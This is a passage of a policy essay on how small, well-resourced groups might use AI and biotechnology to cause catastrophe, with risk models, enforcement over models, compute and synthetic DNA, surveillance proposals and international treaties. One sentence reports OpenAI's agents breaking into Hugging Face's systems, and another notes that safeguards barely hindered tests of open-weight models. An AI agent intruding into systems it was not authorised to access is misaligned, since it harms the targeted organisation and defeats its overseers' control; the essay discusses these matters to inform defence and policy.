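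If a group bluffs about having a working weapon, its victims may believe it and might attack a state they wrongly suspect of sheltering the group. Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss a more deliberate deception, in which terrorists attack a nuclear power and plant evidence that a rival state was responsible. They also worry that a government might overreact, for instance by hastily removing the safeguards from a powerful AI to hunt terrorists.

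Error may be the most common danger. Torres thinks that far more people might cause a catastrophe by accident than on purpose, and notes that even a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control once contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly bird flu strain. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, attributes a flu pandemic in the 1970s to a strain preserved in a laboratory. Attackers could also make mistakes. A sect could release its weapon too early, or a group that wanted to kill only its enemies could choose a disease that infected everyone.

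Such mistakes become more likely when many groups can act without one another's consent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning laboratories could each publish a risky discovery, and each estimates whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. If publishing is a bad idea, most will probably realise this, but the laboratory that most underestimates the danger may publish anyway, and the others cannot take the information back.

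If each of n groups acts with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 10 groups has a 1% chance of going ahead, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is just under 10%. With 100 groups it is 63%, although no group has become more reckless. In practice, groups that read the same evidence will tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. If all 100 always made the same decision, it would be 1%.

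In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, for example, someone who disagrees with the government's ban on nuclear physics might publish the secret to show that the ban cannot work. Well-meaning groups can reduce the problem by deferring to one another, such as by going ahead only if most of the others agree. A group that wants a catastrophe will not defer, but the formula still applies to it.

Needing many people has probably prevented some honest mistakes as well as some crimes. In a staff of hundreds, someone is likely to think the plan is too dangerous and may persuade the others. A leader who works with a few friends and many copies of one AI model gets fewer independent opinions.

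### How much prevention has to stop

The number of attempts and their chance of success determine how reliable prevention has to be. Suppose that there are A attempts a year, that prevention intercepts a share r of them, and that each attempt it misses succeeds with probability s. On average there will be A × s × (1 − r) successes a year. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in T years is about

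1 − exp(−A × T × s × (1 − r)).

If one group tried each year, and each attempt that wasn't intercepted had a 10% chance of success, disaster would be almost certain within a century without any interception. Intercepting 90% of attempts would still leave a 63% risk over the century, and intercepting 99% would leave about 10%. Getting the risk below 1% would require intercepting about 99.9% of attempts.

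If attempts are a hundred times rarer, at one a century, intercepting 90% of them is enough. The table gives the interception rate that keeps the risk over a century to about 1%.

| Attempts | If 10% of missed attempts succeed | If 1% of missed attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a year | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 1 a year | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 every 10 years | 99% | 90% |
| 1 every 100 years | 90% | No interception needed |

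Ordinary policing does not stop anywhere near 99.9% of any common crime, but it might stop 90% of large, conspicuous projects. So whether the world needs a radically new kind of enforcement depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured.

It would also be hard to tell whether a system was reliable enough. To be 95% confident that it intercepts at least 99.9% of attempts, its operators would have to see it stop about 3,000 in a row. At one attempt a year, that would take about 3,000 years. Confirming a 90% rate with the same confidence would take only 29 successes in a row, but at one attempt a century, that would also take almost 3,000 years. Mock attacks would provide evidence sooner, though they test only the methods the testers think of.

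### Sotos's model

Sotos, a physician, used similar mathematics to investigate why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. In his model, E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y).

This is the unilateralist's curse repeated every year. The median civilisation lasts about 0.7/(E × P) years.

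Sotos estimates that E is currently about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he counted the people who wrote scientific articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. There were more than 1.5 million, of whom almost 180,000 had written at least five. He claims only that a new discovery could give many of these people the means to end civilisation.

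If E rose to 10,000 and P were one in ten million, the risk would reach 1% after about ten years and 50% after about 700. If E were a million, P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the ten-year risk under 1%, and Sotos suspects that human nature makes so low a P impossible. If E grew by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years would fall to about 190.

Sotos assumes that every attack succeeds and that better defences reduce the number of people able to launch one. His E × P therefore corresponds to A × s × (1 − r), the expected number of successes a year. In either model, keeping the risk over a century below 1% means allowing no more than about one success every 10,000 years.

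His large values of E apply to a world in which ordinary scientists can end civilisation. Far fewer groups have large resources, which makes the problem easier. Suppose there are 10,000 of them. If one in ten thousand tried each year, there would be one attempt a year, and prevention would have to be 99.9% reliable. If one in a million tried each year, there would be one attempt a century, and 90% reliability would be enough. It is hard to say which rate is closer to the truth, since no group appears ever to have made an attempt with a realistic chance of success.

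### Guesses and correlated failures

All the inputs to these calculations are guesses. The 1% limit is a choice, and a fairly lenient one when more than a billion lives are at stake. The value of s depends on what counts as success. A 10% chance seems much too high for extinction, given how hard it is to reach every survivor, but is less implausible for civilisational devastation.

The chance of success will also change over time. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks whether scientists will ever discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. He points out that whether a method is such a recipe depends partly on what else exists. For example, a pathogen that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune.

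Being unsure how many attempts there will be doesn't justify planning for only a few. Someone who thinks one attempt a year and one a century are equally likely needs an interception rate of about 99.8% to keep the overall risk at 1%, assuming s is 10%. Even someone who gives the higher figure only a 10% chance needs about 99%, because nearly all of the risk still comes from the possibility of frequent attempts.

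The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Three checks that each catch 90% of attempts would together catch 99.9%, but only if an attempt that gets past one is no more likely to get past the others. A single trick could easily defeat all three if they relied on the same AI model. If each attempt had a 1% chance of using such a trick, the checks would miss about 1.1% of attempts. With one attempt a year, that would raise the chance of at least one success over a century from about 10% to about 67%.

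Correlation between failures can also reduce the risk. Suppose that prevention has a 99.9% chance of working perfectly for the whole century and a 0.1% chance of not working at all. On average it still intercepts 99.9% of attempts. But because the failures all fall in the same case, and civilisation can end only once, the chance of disaster is 0.1% instead of 1%.

Sotos overlooks this when he writes that any spread in P around its average would shorten the expected survival time. He is right if the average is known and some actors are more dangerous than others. But if the uncertainty is about a single P that applies to everyone, spread makes survival more likely. For example, if the yearly risk is definitely 1%, civilisation has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1.99%, the average is the same but the chance rises to about 56%.

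Attempts may also be correlated. Amodei observes that mass murder follows fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s but later became rarer, while mass shootings became more common. No new technology explains the change. If one group came close to destroying civilisation, others might copy it, so a long period without attempts would be weak evidence that the next decade would be safe.

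Attackers can also choose when to act. If monitoring breaks down 1% of the time, for instance during wars, 1% of randomly timed attempts will meet no resistance. But if half of the attackers can wait for a breakdown, about half of all attempts will meet no resistance.

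## Enforcement: controlling access and catching attempts

A group that wants to build a weapon with AI has to get a capable model, find compute to run it, buy materials and services, find a place to prepare, and then act. The authorities have a chance to stop the group at each stage. No single check has to be nearly perfect if the others catch what it misses, but one convincing cover story may get the group past several of them.

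Early checks leave more time to investigate, but they raise weaker suspicions because renting a model or equipping a laboratory is legal and common.

### Access to capable models

A company that runs a model for customers can monitor them and close their accounts. It can also restrict the model's most dangerous capabilities to people it has vetted. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI limited the full hacking capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

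A rich group can afford far more use of AI than a poor one, and it may also look like a company with good reasons to want restricted capabilities. But money alone doesn't buy unmonitored access from a careful provider, so the main gaps in enforcement are still theft and misuse by the developer's own leaders.

Some recent laws add an outside check on developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk of models giving expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, and they may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI law requires developers of the most capable models to reduce large-scale risks,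 protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

These laws depend heavily on what developers report about themselves, and a fine would not deter an executive who wanted to end civilisation. Their protections for employees who speak up are probably the most useful provision against such a person. The laws also do little to stop a group that already has a model.

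Anyone can obtain an open-weight model without being detected. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, explains that developers who publish a model's parameters permanently lose the ability to monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model. Safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of two such models.

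Open-weight models also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI company Hugging Face used one to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

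Governments have not settled on a policy. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but as of August 2026 it reportedly did not cover open ones. China, whose companies publish many of the best open-weight models, went further on 16 October 2026 by proposing to require export licences for the parameters and other core technology of its most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which would trigger the requirement: 10^26 operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on some public measure.

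The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that China's commerce ministry cited the risk that non-state actors would use AI to attack infrastructure. But its draft export controls exempt models that are already public, and the government promised streamlined licensing for open-source technology. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. It also interprets much of the draft as protecting Chinese intellectual property. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) gives 15 November as the end of the public consultation.

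Some groups in the United States are instead pushing for open models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes that leading developers regularly publish capable models that have passed independent risk evaluations, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The courts might also limit what Congress can do. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

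### How long access limits last

Limits on a closed model keep a capability from the public only until someone releases an open-weight model that has it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading open model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. In the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking ability. Lyptus Research estimated a gap of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI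 offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

These estimates agree fairly well, but they may be too low. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag of a few months can also mean a big difference in ability when progress is fast. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its result applies only to hacking and doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed ones made in April 2026. The lag for biological weapons could be longer or shorter.

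Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that permanent limits are hard because the price of any given capability keeps falling. To slow the most advanced developers, a government can watch a few enormous data centres, but to keep terrorists from getting help with smallpox, it has to restrict a fixed capability and watch a growing number of people.

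She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, so controls would become more invasive and less effective. At first, inspectors could track large stocks of uranium. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

Toner therefore proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Hospitals and power companies could improve their computer security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. She also supports testing to reveal dangerous capabilities early and delaying open release to lengthen the buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that controlling who develops and gets AI becomes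 less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also reduce the harm that a given capability does once it has spread.

The difficulty is that preparation may take longer than the buffer lasts. If defenders need M months, the open-weight lag is L months and early testing gives W months of extra warning, people remain exposed for

M − L − W

months. With a lag of 6 months, no extra warning and a two-year programme of repairs, the exposure lasts 18 months. A year of warning and a six-month delay in open release would eliminate it.

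That might be achievable for software. But defenders have to distribute repairs as well as write them, and each repair can help attackers find the flaw it fixes. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Protection against pandemics takes much longer. Two years would not be enough to clean the air in most of the world's public buildings.

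Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will be enough. If AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive within a few years, she thinks humanity's chances are poor. Someone might also find a way to make models that are already public much more capable, which would leave no buffer. A thief or a disloyal executive could also use a model without waiting for an open release.

### Compute

Chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers can all notice large amounts of compute, and governments can require them to report it. A group would find it very hard to hide training an advanced model from scratch. A common data-centre chip does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, training with 10^26 operations, the threshold in both the Chinese draft and California's law, would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A group with 100 chips would need almost 80 years.

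But a group that can run somebody else's model doesn't need to train one. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Toner thinks export controls on chips could realistically limit who can build the largest clusters, but would be useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that when capable models run on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse or verify what people do with them any longer. This is true of a single conversation with a model, but less true of a group that wants AI to do the work of thousands of people. Such a group needs many chips, and somebody has to sell them, house them and supply the electricity.

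A poor group would have to rent this compute, so a cloud company would at least know how much it used, but a rich group can buy chips and install them in its own building. The seller would know about the purchase, but thousands of ordinary companies make similar purchases. Even a cloud company may not be able to tell weapons research from drug research, especially if it has promised not to look at its customers' data. We can therefore learn much more from watching compute about which groups are capable of a large project than about what they intend.

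In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of published models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because, unlike files, they cannot be copied freely.

### Sensitive materials and services

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium was a physical bottleneck, though they still took decades of diplomacy, constant spending and even military confrontation. Biology has no bottleneck as narrow, but the closest may be synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies or make on benchtop machines. Companies that sell DNA can check who the buyer is and whether the order matches anything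 dangerous.

On 5 November 2026, the US government made these checks compulsory for the researchers it funds. They must buy synthetic DNA and new benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

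The policy largely misses well-resourced small groups, because they can pay for research without a federal grant. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says Congress could cover all other buyers and that the legal text already exists. The policy also applies only in the United States and doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. Esvelt, the biologist who proposed the "delay, detect, defend" plan, hopes companies that have to screen some customers will choose to screen them all.

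Screening could spread abroad in the same way. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives.

Screening also needs constant maintenance. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which screening software missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. Screening companies distributed a fix before the study appeared. From 13 October 2026, an American standard was due to require companies to recognise sequences by what they do, not only by their resemblance to a listed danger. Eleven days before that date, the promised guidance had not appeared, according to Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear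 Playbook* (2026). 王 reports that the agency that must carry out the November policy has little time and no certain funding.

Even the goals for screening are modest compared with what stopping a civilisation-ending weapon might require. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% screened and 90% of those did it well, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have a 72% chance of detection. That would help in a system with several checks, but it would be a poor last line of defence.

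Monrad and colleagues also want suppliers and governments to limit what they disclose, so that a would-be attacker can't tell which companies have weak screening. This secrecy gives the remaining 28% some protective value, because a buyer who doesn't know which suppliers are careless risks discovery with every order. But a refused order helps the police only if the supplier reports it.

### Preparation and the act

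Once a group starts work, its neighbours, landlords, contractors and employees may notice. Customs officers may inspect its deliveries, and safety inspectors may visit. These people are much closer to the crime than a chip seller, but most of them are not looking for it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes the American record of intercepting dangerous biological material as "defined more by luck than by design". Border agents can seize a suspicious sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it, and authorities have found unlicensed laboratories by accident.

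Bostrom suggests several measures that would make safety in biology depend less on luck. Governments could require background checks for staff in some kinds of laboratory, monitor those staff and require licences for amateur work. They could also restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine. These measures would inconvenience many honest scientists, but general surveillance would inconvenience far more people.

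A rich group can build on its own land, as Aum Shinrikyo did, rather than work where other people come and go, as poor groups usually do. If AI means the group needs few employees who might tip off the police, inspectors could partly compensate by choosing which sites to visit based on the equipment there.

At the last stage, there may be too little time to stop an attack. Bostrom writes that interception depends on how long the weapon takes to use, how visible the steps are and whether they look different from legal activity. Police may stop a truck carrying a bomb, but if someone releases a contagious pathogen, the first sign may be patients in hospital, and arresting the culprit won't stop the epidemic.

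The threat of punishment won't deter Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" either, but it can still deter the suppliers and technicians, who generally expect to go on living afterwards. That could be enough to stop a group that still needs them.

### Whether wealth makes a group easier to find

If an attempt requires large resources, enforcers have far fewer suspects to check. Suppose 10,000 groups could afford a serious attempt, and one of them is planning it. A check that flags 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce about 100 false alarms, few enough for inspectors to visit every site. The same check on 8 billion individuals would produce about 80 million false alarms.

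But a check that accurate may not exist for wealthy groups. A large order of chips or laboratory equipment that would be suspicious from a person with no business is routine from a company. A rich group can own a real company, hire lawyers to contest a search, keep its computers on private premises and operate in a country with little government scrutiny. Aum had most of these advantages. Its legal status as a religious organisation made the Japanese police reluctant to investigate it, even after complaints and disappearances.

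Wealth makes a group easier to notice but harder to tell apart from a legitimate organisation. Regulators can address this by basing rules on what a group owns rather than on whether it seems suspicious. Nuclear plants accept routine inspection even though almost none of their owners intend harm. If everyone with more than a certain number of chips, or with certain laboratory equipment, had to admit inspectors, a good reputation and good lawyers would do little to protect a group planning an attack.

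Groups in friendly jurisdictions are a bigger problem, because inspectors cannot enter a building in another country without an agreement between the states. Insiders are the worst case, because a faction that controls part of a government may also control the inspectors, and its equipment may be secret for legitimate military reasons. The claim that large resources make a group conspicuous is therefore most accurate for a sect or a rich individual in a well-governed country, and least accurate for people who already run powerful institutions.

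Falling prices also limit how long this approach can work. If 10 million groups could afford an attempt, the same check would produce 100,000 false alarms. Inspecting everyone who could afford one would eventually mean inspecting ordinary people.

### Preventive policing at full strength

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city and impossible to deter. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

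In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer over an audio link or send a drone, an inspector or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts, and machines and people monitor the officers for abuse.

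Bostrom estimates that if the tags cost $140 per person per year, the system could cover the world for less than 1% of world GDP, and might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. The number of officers needed would depend mostly on how often the AI raised false alarms. If it wrongly flagged each person once in ten years and each review took ten minutes, about 46,000 officers could review the alarms in eight-hour shifts. If it wrongly flagged each person once a week, the system would need about 24 million officers.

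Bostrom mentions another extreme possibility, that states without universal monitoring might imprison anyone whom unreliable indicators gave more than a 1% chance of destroying a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would likely strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. For dangers that give no such warning, he thinks the political will may never appear.

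The design is weak when AI does most of the work. The tags would reveal a person assembling a bomb by hand, but someone who types a short instruction to a thousand AI agents does almost nothing that would look suspicious on camera. A system meant to stop small groups with AI would have to monitor computers at least as closely as people. The people who controlled that system would also be another small, well-resourced group.

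Universal surveillance is necessary only if nearly anyone could destroy civilisation. If the threat is limited to a few thousand wealthy groups, inspectors could concentrate on data centres, laboratories and sellers of sensitive materials.

They could also learn less about each one. A sniffer dog at an airport shows whether a bag contains explosives without revealing the rest of its contents, and computers can do something similar. SecureDNA, a screening system that Esvelt helped to create, uses encryption to compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences, so that neither the order nor the list has to be disclosed. Toner mentions early research on chips that could enforce rules while preserving their owners' privacy, although she is pessimistic about using such features against terrorists.

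Narrow systems of this kind detect only what they were designed to detect, so they could miss a new kind of weapon. The choice between narrow and universal monitoring therefore depends on how likely someone is to discover a cheap weapon that no one foresaw.

### Objections to stronger policing

A government that could watch everyone might be more dangerous than the plotters. Bostrom concedes that total surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority force everyone to conform. A bad world government might also last indefinitely, because it could forbid the experiments that would show people a better alternative. But he says almost nothing more about the drawbacks because he considers them well known. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that someone who looks for new reasons to want stronger government should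 also look for new reasons to fear it.

Governments have killed tens of millions of their own people through massacres and avoidable famines, far more than any private group has. Critics add that a surveillance state would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it a reason to treat political opposition as a threat to civilisation.

For a rough comparison, suppose total surveillance cut the chance that a small group destroys the world this century from 10% to 1%. Someone who considered permanent tyranny equally bad should reject the surveillance if it created more than a 9% chance of such tyranny. Bostrom argues only that the danger from destructive technology is a reason for surveillance and global governance, which people should weigh against the reasons on the other side. He does not claim to know which risk is greater.

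Hanson also doubts that the danger is growing. He had seen no data showing that small groups can do more damage than before with guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons using a standard index of lethality and found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. An assault rifle and a nuclear bomb were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons "require big support teams".

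This is good evidence about the past, but it also fits the argument that people were the limiting factor. If heavy weapons have been out of reach partly because they need large teams, the absence of a trend is little guide to what will happen once AI can replace those teams. The objection still has force, because nobody has yet shown that AI has increased the damage small groups do. A series of attacks that became more destructive as models improved would be strong evidence, but it would come only after people had been harmed.

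Hanson worries more generally that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme scenarios can justify almost any policy, and it is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely ones that call for less. He suggests improving the quality of government first, so that people could get the benefits of more government with fewer of the downsides.

Other critics of the hypothesis think that faster technological progress would be safer than control. Most dangerous inventions may have an antidote, such as a vaccine for a disease, and faster progress would bring it sooner. If a danger would appear in 10 years and its antidote in 20, doubling the pace would shorten the vulnerable period from 10 years to 5. With a 2% risk of disaster in each vulnerable year, the total risk would fall from about 18% to about 10%.

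The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same and that an antidote works as soon as someone invents it. Faster progress would probably give attackers more options each year, and factories and hospitals cannot double their pace just because research does. But the critics are right that restrictions can delay antidotes along with weapons, especially since honest researchers are most likely to obey them.

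Governments can't simply wait for proof, because in some scenarios, as Bostrom points out, the surveillance would have to exist before anyone invented the weapon. But if they act early, they may build a permanent surveillance system against a danger that never comes. Inspecting large data centres and laboratories would be a more cautious start, particularly if the law authorising the inspections expires unless legislators renew it.

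## Stabilisation between states: agreement, deterrence or dominance

Good enforcement at home does not protect a country from a group that works abroad. Contagious pathogens and copied AI models cross borders, so one state that shelters, tolerates or fails to notice a dangerous group exposes all the others.

Afghanistan's Taliban government sheltered al-Qaeda while it prepared the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials elsewhere may tolerate a group because it pays them or threatens only their enemies. Rich, well-governed states can fail to notice such a group, as Japan did with Aum Shinrikyo. A government that lacks trained inspectors may welcome help, but one that shelters a group will respond only to pressure.

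A few lax countries can undo much of the others' enforcement, because a rich group can choose where to operate. Suppose most states stop 99.9% of attempts, but one group in twenty moves to a country that stops only half. The share of attempts that get through rises from 0.1% to about 2.6%.

Stabilisation means making it unlikely that any group can destroy the world, and it requires some influence over what happens inside other states. Existing law provides little of that influence. Since 2004, Resolution 1540 of the UN Security Council has obliged every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups, but the committee that oversees it has no inspectors and relies mostly on states' own reports. States could go further by agreeing on stricter rules, threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects, or letting one country or coalition grow strong enough to impose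 rules on the rest.

### A treaty on compute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's governance team, present a full draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They mainly fear loss of control, but expect a halt to reduce misuse as well. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country.

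The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, which is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and give written approval. They would check that the developer used only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could continue training existing models, but only up to 10^23 operations.

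To enforce these limits, states would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. At optimistic efficiency, someone with 16 chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week, enough to train a small model unobserved, but would need about two years to perform the 10^24 operations for a forbidden one.

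Limits on compute would not stay effective for long by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After two years, a model that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^23, and 16 chips could train it in under three months. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they argue that otherwise governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

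A state that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its AI hardware. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including private groups and countries outside the treaty. These actions range from cyberattacks and chip seizures to airstrikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or destroy its large clusters first, and it could still face protective actions afterwards.

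The draft is much stricter with small countries than with the two that lead it. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council, which must agree unanimously before inspectors can make a surprise visit to a suspected site. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. The United States and China would depend heavily on their own spies to check on each other, which the draft explicitly provides for.

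Scher and colleagues accept that humanity would forgo some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. But they think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence might answer to nobody.

### What inspectors could and could not verify

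Large data centres are the easiest to find. According to Scher and colleagues, sites with more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and intelligence agencies can probably find sites a tenth as large. They are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 chips could be found, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments could search for these smaller clusters with sales records, interviews and rewards for informants, but only if they want to find them.

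Verification between superpowers does not have to be perfect. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI progress, said that each side needs to account for a very large majority of the other's chips. Any secret data centre would then be too small relative to the declared ones to be a serious threat.

That reasoning is sound for a race between states, where the outcome depends on who has more AI. It is much less reassuring about a group that wants to build a weapon, because the group needs only enough AI for its project, however much others have. A hidden cluster too small to affect the balance between the United States and China could still supply a sect with more labour than it could recruit.

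Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Kokotajlo thinks it is fairly easy to establish where chips are and whether they are switched on, but that telling apart different kinds of work requires more research, and doing so without exposing state secrets requires more still. One promising method is for inspectors to slow the connections between chips. Training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so the data centre could still serve customers but not train anything large.

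Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that it may take another two to five years to develop chips that can reliably report on their own use, even when a government secretly tries to tamper with them. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, or owners would have to turn their chips off.

Forbidden research would be the hardest thing to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. That is few enough for inspectors to interview them regularly and notice if many disappear into a secret programme. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without attracting attention.

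Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this difficulty could make a decades-long pause fail. If the leading country stopped completely and a secret project kept improving its methods at the recent rate, the project could catch up in a little over two years with a tenth of the compute, and in about four and a half years with a hundredth. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would work on AI and have fewer chips for experiments. Carlsmith concludes that controls on compute could plausibly gain a few years. He also warns that the surveillance needed to rule out secret research everywhere would be much more frightening than inspections of data centres.

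### Nuclear precedents

The first attempt to put nuclear technology under international control failed. In June 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working.

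The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned and destroyed first, and would not give up its veto. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The order of the steps was a large part of the problem, because the plan required the Soviet Union to stop trying to catch up while the United States still had the weapon, and to trust it to disarm later. Scher and colleagues avoid this by having both powers stop together and giving each a veto. These terms make their draft easier for a superpower to sign, but the veto removes what Baruch thought would make punishment credible.

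A less ambitious system worked better. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while the others promise not to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency monitors more than 700 facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and about 23,000 seals that reveal tampering. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

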